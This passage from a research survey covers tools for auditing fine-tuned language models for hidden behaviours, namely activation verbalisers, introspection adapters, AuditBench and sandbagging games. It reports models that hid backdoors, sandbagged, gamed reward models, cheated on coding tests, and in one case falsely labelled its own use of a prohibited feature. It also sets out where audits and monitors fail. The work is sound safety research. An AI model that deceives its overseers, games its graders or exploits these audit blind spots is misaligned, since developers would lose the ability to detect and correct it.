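The reconstruction objective also does not require the descriptions to be true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. For example, a describer could swap the words "honest" and "deceptive" every time, and its paired reconstructor could swap them back. The reconstruction scores would be unaffected, but the descriptions would mislead every human reader.

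Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the describer might name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

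Denamganaï measured how much this matters to a reader by asking an AI judge to pick the true account of a conversation from among several rivals with one or two altered claims. The test covered about 190 real conversations. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means it was always right. Judges that read the conversation scored 92–100%. Those that read the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, although the descriptions were usually enough to identify the conversation they came from.

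An auditor normally has the conversation, so it is harder and more useful to find something the conversation doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tested one such task, determining whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

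### Results on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on tasks closer to an audit.

| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal facts about an author that the model can't reliably state | 901 blog posts (author's age), 996 book excerpts (period) and 849 essays (first language) | Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text under almost all of 32 question wordings |
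| Tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | 438 answers that the hint changed and 438 that were wrong either way | Improved during the first 100 training steps, then stopped improving |
| Reveal that the model invented a result | 62 office tasks made impossible, keeping those where Qwen reliably invented an answer | About 1% false positives, but detection varied greatly between training runs |
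| Name a secret word | 20 Taboo models with 100 prompts each, three guesses per description | Kept improving for most of the training |

The result on author facts may not hold for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the same facts much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for a verbaliser to add.

Each autoencoder trained for 500 steps. Every score rose during the first 100, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model had reached an answer to a maths problem later fell while reconstruction kept improving. This shows the practical consequence of Denamganaï's proof, which is that a developer who chooses the version with the best reconstruction score may be choosing a worse auditing tool.

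Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the describer for true claims and penalising it for false ones. Doing this for fifty steps at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the describer avoided false claims by becoming vague.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses these autoencoders in audits before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. While training Claude Mythos Preview, researchers saw the model use a programming feature that the task prohibited and add a label stating that it had not. The descriptions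 of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

Audits also use the descriptions to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they contained signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations it checked. The rate also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, even where the model had expressed no suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if an activation only registered how artificial a prompt looks. The evidence shows that the descriptions respond to some difference between tests and real use, but it is still unclear whether this reflects a belief about being tested.

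The clearest controlled result comes from the Haiku model that exploited its scoring system. Without access to the training data, investigators who used a natural language autoencoder found the model's motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those who did not. Autoencoders trained at a later layer described individual symptoms but not the motive. Even with an autoencoder, investigators missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts, so failing to find a hidden motive this way is weak evidence that a model has none.

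### Does a verbaliser read the activation or restate the text?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a verbaliser might recover that text and describe it. Researchers call this text inversion, and the auditor would learn nothing new from it.

The descriptions do copy some of the text. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest verbatim quotation from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Much of a high reconstruction score can therefore come from restated text.

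Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a description cannot contain the whole input, because it is shorter than the texts used in training. This rules out copying the whole text but not summarising it. A better test is to ask for information that the text doesn't contain.

Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles were right about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained copy of the open models was right about 5% of the time. The oracles must have drawn on something other than the text, though most of their answers were wrong.

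The strongest control keeps the text the same and changes the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three Taboo versions of each base model, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical, the verbaliser's descriptions named the model's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbaliser that only restated the text would have given the same descriptions for all three versions.

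This shows that verbalisers can recover what fine-tuning added, but not that any given sentence in a description is true. A single hidden word is also much easier to check than a hidden aim.

### When the audited model has changed

A platform can't afford to train a new verbaliser for every upload, so it would want to train one for each popular base model and use it on all of that model's fine-tuned versions. Torrielli and colleagues did this with publicly released verbalisers for four base models. On the twelve Taboo models, the verbalisers had no further training, and their descriptions included the concealed word at 14–27% of token positions.

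An auditor can find the word without describing every position. Each description is about 130 tokens long, so describing them all takes a lot of compute. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to pick positions from the structure of the conversation, such as where the user's message ends. Describing only the 5% of positions it ranked highest achieved 96% of the success rate of describing every position. But this simple model was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of secret, which an auditor of an unfamiliar upload would not have.

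How well a verbaliser transfers depends on how much the model has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured reconstruction on fine-tuned versions of the same four base models. Reconstruction was about as good as on the original, or slightly better, for lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models. The variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Taboo versions of Llama-3.3-70B on prompts about the secret. The original verbaliser was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which the developer had trained further on more than five trillion tokens of mostly code.

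An auditor can detect a failure as severe as the one on Qwen2.5-Coder by measuring the reconstruction before trusting the descriptions. The Llama case is less clear because Torrielli and colleagues still recovered the secret words from their Llama versions. A drop in reconstruction therefore does not necessarily mean that the tool has stopped working.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbaliser the difference δ instead of a single activation. They compared this with other methods on three Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI grader scored each method's account of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55, an activation oracle 3.18 and the natural language autoencoder 2.67. An investigator that could only prompt the models, at most five times, averaged 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened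 with the genre of a text and mentioned its subject in passing, and the investigator reading them often mistook the genre for the finding.

These organisms were narrowly trained, which favours differencing. When Karvonen and colleagues trained similar models on data that was half ordinary chat, the lens and the oracle each averaged 2 out of 5. A grade of 2 meant that the method revealed the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with it.

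### Blind spots from training on the suspect model

If a verbaliser transfers badly, the obvious remedy is to train one on the audited model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva found that this can make an oracle worse at finding the very thing the auditor wants. They trained oracles on activations from Taboo models and compared three cases. The clearest results came from models fine-tuned only on Taboo data:

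| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The loss was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and a "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller on these models.

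A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle had apparently learned to leave the word out, plausibly because the word was present in every activation it trained on, whatever the question, and so never helped it tell one answer from another.

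Training on a suspect model does not always have this effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their autoencoder from a copy of the Haiku model that exploited its scoring system, and the autoencoder still helped investigators find the motive. But the Taboo result is a reason to keep an oracle trained on the original model and compare its answers with the new oracle's. This precaution is least useful after heavy fine-tuning, when the original oracle is most likely to fail.

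### Failures with and without an adversary

Most of these failures happened without anyone trying to cause them. The verbalisers produce false details about harmless text, and the blind spots came from the standard way of training an oracle. Mixing general chat into the training data to keep a model useful also weakens the trace that differencing depends on. Training a model on trillions of tokens of code can make an existing verbaliser useless. An auditor who meets one of these problems therefore can't conclude that the uploader is hiding something, though the problems still help an uploader who is.

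Whoever plants a backdoor need not know anything about the audit. As with WeightWatch, an auditor who never tries the trigger may see little sign of the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other methods can detect it in the activations, and a verbaliser built from that model might share the limitation.

Only an adaptive adversary would make a model's activations look harmless to a particular probe or verbaliser while preserving the behaviour. None of the experiments described here included such an adversary. The Taboo models, like those in AuditBench, were trained only to keep something out of their answers.

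## Can a model be trained to report what it has learned?

Few fine-tuned models describe their hidden behaviour when an auditor asks about it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes and got a correct description less than 10% of the time. An activation verbaliser avoids this problem by using a second model. The alternative is to train a small adapter that makes the fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour, so the auditor needs no trigger and doesn't have to choose which activations to examine.

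### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers fine-tuned 4,760 copies of one base model with rank-one LoRA adapters. Each copy learned to mention one topic, such as the NBA or Lady Gaga, in its answers, but only when the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. The researchers used 4,660 of the copies to train one further adapter to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and kept the other 100, whose topics did not appear in that training, for testing.

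An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (almost identical). On Qwen3-4B, answers to the same question averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An AI agent also did poorly, even with 100 chances to query the original and fine-tuned models side by side. The adapter still scored about 4.6 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not just learned to recognise one form of trigger.

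However, the adapter could report only the kind of behaviour it had been trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on models that had each learned a made-up news story, and it scored an average of 4.22 for stating the headline. When they swapped the two adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Both scores are close to what the models scored when asked directly without an adapter.

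The method also failed to recover triggers. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five base models. They suggest, while calling it partly speculation, that a trigger is harder to recover than a behaviour. A network might recognise its trigger the way a program checks a password against a stored fingerprint, without containing the password itself. An auditor could therefore learn what a backdoor does but not what triggers it.

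### How to train an introspection adapter

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to larger models and much more varied behaviours, and added a second stage of training. They consider model size the most important of the three changes. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first implanted known behaviours from eight categories in 682 copies of the base model. One copy introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, one played down fire risks and one always chose the cheapest home. Other copies had a harmful behaviour mixed with harmless distractions, or deliberately gave wrong answers on some subject unless the prompt included a password. To make the training data, the researchers usually told a model to behave in the chosen way and kept the answers that did. They tried to remove easy clues by rewriting answers that stated the rule outright, adding examples with the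 wrong trigger and a normal answer, and mixing in ordinary chat.

They then trained one adapter, R, across the copies to minimise

L(R) = −E[log p(y | x, M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ R)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the base model, and Δᵢ is the adapter that gives copy i its behaviour. Both stay fixed.
- R is the introspection adapter, the only part that changes.
- ⊕ means "with this adapter applied".
- x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of the behaviour.
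- p is the probability that the combined model gives to y when asked x.
- E is the average over copies, questions and descriptions.

The probability p of a description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a description has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, p is 0.125 and the loss is 2.08. If each probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32.

Every copy gets the same R and much the same questions, so memorised answers can't lower the loss very far. To lower it further, R has to make the answer depend on what Δᵢ added. If R can't do that, the lowest loss it can reach comes from answers that name behaviours common in training.

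The last stage aims to reduce invented reports. The researchers held back 10% of the behaviours, used the adapter to generate reports on the model copies with those behaviours, and had an AI judge score each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired a report that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Using direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained the adapter to make the better report in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

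This is expensive to set up because it requires building hundreds of models, and each popular base model needs its own adapter. After that, a platform could afford to audit uploads often, since each audit only requires attaching the adapter and asking questions.

### Results on unfamiliar models

The hardest test of generalisation used nine models covertly fine-tuned, with other researchers' methods, to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The models behaved normally in plain text. The adapter's training had included no encrypted text and no models with their refusals removed.

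Shenoy and colleagues asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached. Another AI model condensed about 100 answers into the five most likely behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any of the five was right. With five attempts per model, 26 of 45 attempts succeeded (57.8%), and at least one attempt succeeded for seven of the nine models. Between 7% and 28% of the individual answers were correct, depending on the model. The reports described a readiness to comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

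The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same procedure would flag a harmless model. Shenoy and colleagues say, about a different test, that they had no benign fine-tuned models of this size to use as a control. In one example counted as a success, the second of the five guesses was correct. The first guess was that the model discouraged people from seeking emergency medical care, which the researchers identify as a common false report.

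They also tested a reward-model sycophant, which exploits 52 biases in its reward model (the system that scores its answers) and hides that it does so. Rank truncation had revealed few of the biases in a model of this kind. Across 100 general questions, the sycophant admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. But it never stated its central objective of getting high scores from the reward model. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, and its training never required it to find a common purpose behind several.

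The adapter also outperformed earlier tools on AuditBench and gave a weak signal on two models that hid their abilities.

An auditor may also want to know about behaviours in the base model, since its developer could have put them there. To test whether an adapter can report these, the researchers trained one on fine-tuned copies of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, and never taught the adapter to report that behaviour. For two such behaviours, the adapter stated them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter the rate was zero. The adapter can therefore report behaviours already in the base model, though less often than those added later.

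### Model size and training variety

Larger models benefited more from an adapter. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed low at every size, so model size alone does not explain the increase.

Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, up to a point. On the 14-billion-parameter model, correct reports of new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, whose models differ more from the training set, they rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of behaviours in each category mattered less, since adapters for the 70-billion-parameter model did just as well on AuditBench when Shenoy and colleagues used only 40%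 of them.

How someone fine-tuned the audited model may also matter. Goel and colleagues' adapter, trained on rank-one changes, also worked on changes of higher rank. On models with all their weights fine-tuned, it worked well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) investigates an introspection adapter's failure on models fine-tuned at rank 64 with the last layers left unchanged. That adapter was trained on models fine-tuned at rank 16 in every layer, so the settings, as well as the behaviours, could have caused the failure. A platform cannot control the settings an uploader chooses.

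### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues describe the false positive rate of introspection adapters as high, meaning that the adapters often report behaviours a model does not have. When they applied an adapter to a model with no implanted behaviour, it tended to report behaviours from the adapter's own training set, especially on the original base model. In another test, they used an adapter whose training had included deliberate underperformance. It reported something like this in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, though none of those models had been trained to underperform deliberately.

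This is unsurprising because every copy used in training had an implanted behaviour, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. In one category, some copies never displayed their behaviour when tested. The adapter still learned to report it, though leaving those copies out made little difference.

An auditor can also get more or fewer reports of harm from the same upload by changing the mix of models used to train the adapter. When the training set included copies that played harmless, helpful roles, the average rate of correct reports of harmful AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that so many benign examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

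It is unclear how far the DPO stage fixes this. The stage increased the share of correct reports, and Shenoy and colleagues think it did so by suppressing invented ones. But as they acknowledge in a shorter account of the work, that share measures only true positives. An adapter could score better on it while producing just as many false positives on harmless models.

The auditor's wording could also produce a false admission, because language models continue from whatever text they are given. If someone starts the model's answer with a false admission, the model is likely to continue it, with or without an adapter. Asking yes-or-no questions about one named behaviour at a time may be safer. An adapter trained on such questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had the behaviour described. An auditor could use open questions to collect suspicions, check them with yes-or-no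 questions, and then try to make the model display the behaviour.

### Self-knowledge or an elicited guess?

Goel and colleagues found evidence of self-knowledge by asking 100 models the same audit question, which contained no hint of what each had learned. The models gave mostly accurate answers about different topics. A guess based on the training topics could not have produced these answers, so the information must have come from the weights.

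Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter draws out an ability the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even adding one fixed vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Such small additions could hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. In a model trained to attach safety warnings to every sentence, words related to safety gear were detectable in the middle layers without any adapter, but they faded before the output unless an adapter was present.

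But this evidence is also compatible with a simpler process. A model trained to mention the NBA might answer "the NBA" because it is inclined to say those words, without representing that it has this habit. The adapter would then be encouraging the model to guess, and the model's fine-tuning would bias the guess. This would explain why reports capture topics and general tendencies but have missed triggers, the cipher and the sycophant's objective. It would also explain why a model with nothing to report produces behaviours from the adapter's training set.

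Researchers disagree about what counts as real introspection. *Looking Inward* (2024) requires a model to report a fact about itself that its training data alone does not reveal, even to another model. An implanted behaviour doesn't clearly qualify, because anyone with the fine-tuning data could infer it. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim to meet this definition. The distinction matters less to a platform, which seldom has the fine-tuning data.

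*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that the input does not reveal, and it must come from a representation *about* those states. The paper re-examines two earlier kinds of experiment, neither involving introspection adapters. In the first, simple classifiers given only the input matched the models' supposed self-reports. In the second, models often mistook an unusual prompt for direct tampering with their activations. Accurate reports from introspection adapters seem to meet the first condition, but nobody has shown that they meet the second.

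Other results are more favourable to self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own dispositions without special training, although the ability does not transfer easily between tasks. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds that models trained on fixed explanations can come to describe their changed behaviour better than their original behaviour. With LoRA, this happened only at sufficiently high ranks.

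For an audit, the more useful question is whether the behaviour and the report have the same cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, using data that contained only choices. Each character had hidden numerical preferences about things like the noise and price of a washing machine.

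Partway through training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A model can therefore learn a behaviour well before it can describe it. In the later version, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things in words to use it.

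Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of an adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, and compared the two patterns. Their average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with faithful reports and 0.08 in 32 models without. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Some of the faithful models had low similarity and may have been reporting accurately for the wrong reasons.

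### An adapter that reads the fine-tuning separately

The behaviours in these adapters' training sets were all implanted deliberately. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident, and a platform would want to know when it has. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two base models from Hugging Face. They measured how each version's answers to 1,523 harmful prompts differed from its base model's, in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in a given category, and by how much.

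In August 2026 they introduced the delta-aware introspection adapter, which changes what the adapter can read. Take one matrix W₀ of the base model with input x. The base model outputs h₀ = W₀x, and the uploaded LoRA adapter adds a further amount Δh. A standard introspection adapter adds its own contribution, which depends only on x:

h = h₀ + Δh + BAx

A and B are the introspection adapter's two small matrices. It can detect the fine-tuning only through the effects of earlier layers on x. The delta-aware version reads the two outputs separately:

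h = h₀ + B[A₀N₀(h₀); A₁N₁(Δh)]

N₀ and N₁ rescale each list of numbers to a standard range, A₀ and A₁ compress the rescaled lists, the semicolon joins the results end to end, and B turns the joined list back into an output. Δh is what the uploaded adapter adds at one matrix for a given input. Other tools instead use activation differences, which come from running two whole models.

The second formula no longer adds Δh directly to the output, so while the auditor asks questions, the fine-tuning influences the model only through the introspection adapter. The result is closer to a verbaliser for the fine-tuning than to a fine-tuned model describing itself.

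Yoshida and colleagues compared the adapters with a probe trained on the same model's activations and with a baseline that always chooses the most common label. Each score below is the mean of accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

| New at test time | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
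| Harm category | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The delta-aware adapter had its clearest advantage when both the model and the category were new, but it still scored low. On the Gemma model, it named the right direction of change 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. The probe did better when only the category was new. The researchers accept that these scores alone do not establish a practical advantage for introspection training.

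There is some evidence that the delta-aware adapter uses the fine-tuning as intended. The researchers took pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, and swapped the fine-tuning contribution Δh between them at individual points in the network. The swap shifted the adapter's answer towards the other model's answer, and did so more than with the standard adapter. They used only pairs for which the answers were already correct, so the test shows how correct reports arise but doesn't explain the failures.

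Unlike a probe, an introspection adapter can also describe a change in prose. The delta-aware version wrote better reports than the standard one in all six combinations of base model and test condition, and both did much better than a fine-tuned model without an adapter. But the same AI model wrote the reference reports and graded the adapters against them, so the grades may partly reflect that model's biases about what a report should mention.

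## How well do audits work on models trained to hide their behaviour?

Auditing a model is much easier when it hasn't been trained to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Results are much less consistent when the model has learned to conceal its behaviour, or when someone has also made the harmless models look suspicious.

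### The AuditBench models

AuditBench is a collection of 56 model organisms for comparing audit tools. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 hidden behaviours in two ways, then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). Every model started as Llama 3.3 70B and plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

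Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, such as invented news stories about PRISM-4, and half from transcripts of conversations.

The milder form of training against confession uses only the rewritten answers described earlier. The stronger form, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also gives the model its confessions as examples of what not to write. After KTO, document-trained models confessed in about 2% of answers and transcript-trained ones in about 1%.

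About 11% of the training pairs for the first KTO models contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. After the researchers retrained these models and repeated every experiment, black-box tools still did best.

An audit can also fail because the model hardly shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models against criteria registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts and, with 95% confidence, at least 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Only seven passed. All 56 larger models show their behaviour more than ordinary Llama does, but that is an easier test to pass.

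### Ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, carries out the audits. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in each experiment it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its suspicions to ten guesses. A separate AI model checks these against the true behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

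This scoring measures how often an audit finds a real hidden behaviour but not how often it reports a false one. The agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses, and all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the agent is never tested on recognising a harmless one.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers and had to describe its hidden behaviour or conclude that it had none. When the model was ordinary Llama, the auditor correctly concluded that it had none in 49% of trials with one system prompt and 53% with another, but rarely did so when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal. In most false alarms, the auditor described a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. This auditor has a similar job to the AuditBench agent but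 is a different system.

### The tools compared

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | White-box | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Next-best tool | Black-box | 53% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Best other white-box tool | White-box | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Scaffolded user sampling; scaffolded text completion | Black-box | Above 50% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
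| Activation oracle | White-box | Best white-box tool in the original comparison; beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Steering with a vector derived from confessions | White-box | Beat chat alone on 6 of 14 behaviours | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder; logit lens (vocabulary words read from a middle layer) | White-box | Limited help | Sheshadri and colleagues |
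| None (chat alone) | Black-box | About 37% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

The percentages are averages over all the models. The figure for chat alone comes from the first version of the benchmark, published in March 2026, so small differences between it and the adapter study's figures mean little.

In user sampling, the agent makes the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text with no chat format. The scaffolded versions of these tools use a second AI model to write up to 100 different starting points and return all the results at once. When the model that favours Anthropic staff had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, saw the model's tone change, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and all 16 of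 another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

White-box tools did better on a model that argues against AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. In the easiest group of models, the agent never found this behaviour through chat alone. It succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with an activation oracle and in three with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in all 16 with scaffolded user sampling, without access to activations.

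A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. Agents with unscaffolded user sampling typically tried it five to ten times and then went back to chatting. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Steering a model towards honesty sometimes made it admit to faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. More capable agents might make better use of the evidence from these tools, so the scores reflect the agent as well as the tool.

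With the introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. But the adapter leads the best black-box tool by only six percentage points. Repeated audits of the same model are not independent, and there are only 14 behaviours, so a different choice of behaviours could change the ranking. The adapter also needs a lot of training, whereas the black-box tools need none.

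### Why the way a behaviour was implanted matters

Document-trained models were easier to audit than transcript-trained ones with nearly every tool, probably because training them not to confess did not remove everything the documents had taught them to say. Text completion works particularly well on them because they were trained on plain text, and a prompt in that form can lead them to produce similar text.

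Transcript-trained models that had also undergone KTO were the hardest to audit. On these models, the agent often did worse with tools that had helped on easier models than with chat alone, because the tools gave few real clues and distracted it from useful questions.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which training method produces models most like future ones that hide their aims. A malicious uploader would more naturally train a model on examples of the desired behaviour than on articles about it, so the results for models trained on transcripts are probably the better guide for a hosting platform.

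Auditors can also get around the training against confession by auditing a second model trained to imitate the first. The distillation study trained fresh copies of Llama, called students, to imitate 14 AuditBench models. After reading three answers, the auditor gave a fully or partly correct description of the behaviour in 78% of trials with the students and 38% with the originals. But with 50 answers to the same direct question, it gave an exact description less often with the students (49% of trials) than with the originals (62%), although the students kept their advantage under the other prompts.

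### Games with a hidden objective

AuditBench automates the auditing game, a test in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues credit Marks and colleagues with introducing these games in 2025. In the original game, which used the first version of the reward-model sycophant, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Researchers can use an AI agent to compare many tools on the same model because it can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after one game.

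Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, offer a tool for models with many hidden biases. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For token v after text x, the method calculates

Δ(v, x) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(base)

The auditor runs both models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the list. If "cake" keeps appearing on these lists for text unrelated to baking, the fine-tuning probably involved baking. The auditor needs the models' output scores but not their activations, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

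On models with implanted biases, Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without searching for any in particular. The auditor still has to work out from these tokens what the model does. In earlier experiments, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data had weakened the Activation Difference Lens. Diff Mining did better than the lens at every ratio tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

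### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it hides an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of whether it could help with cyberattacks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it also had a smaller model that it knew was harmless.

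This design corrects the main weakness of AuditBench's scoring by counting false alarms against the auditor. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each harmless model, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes trained to detect deception. In the second it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models.

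| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

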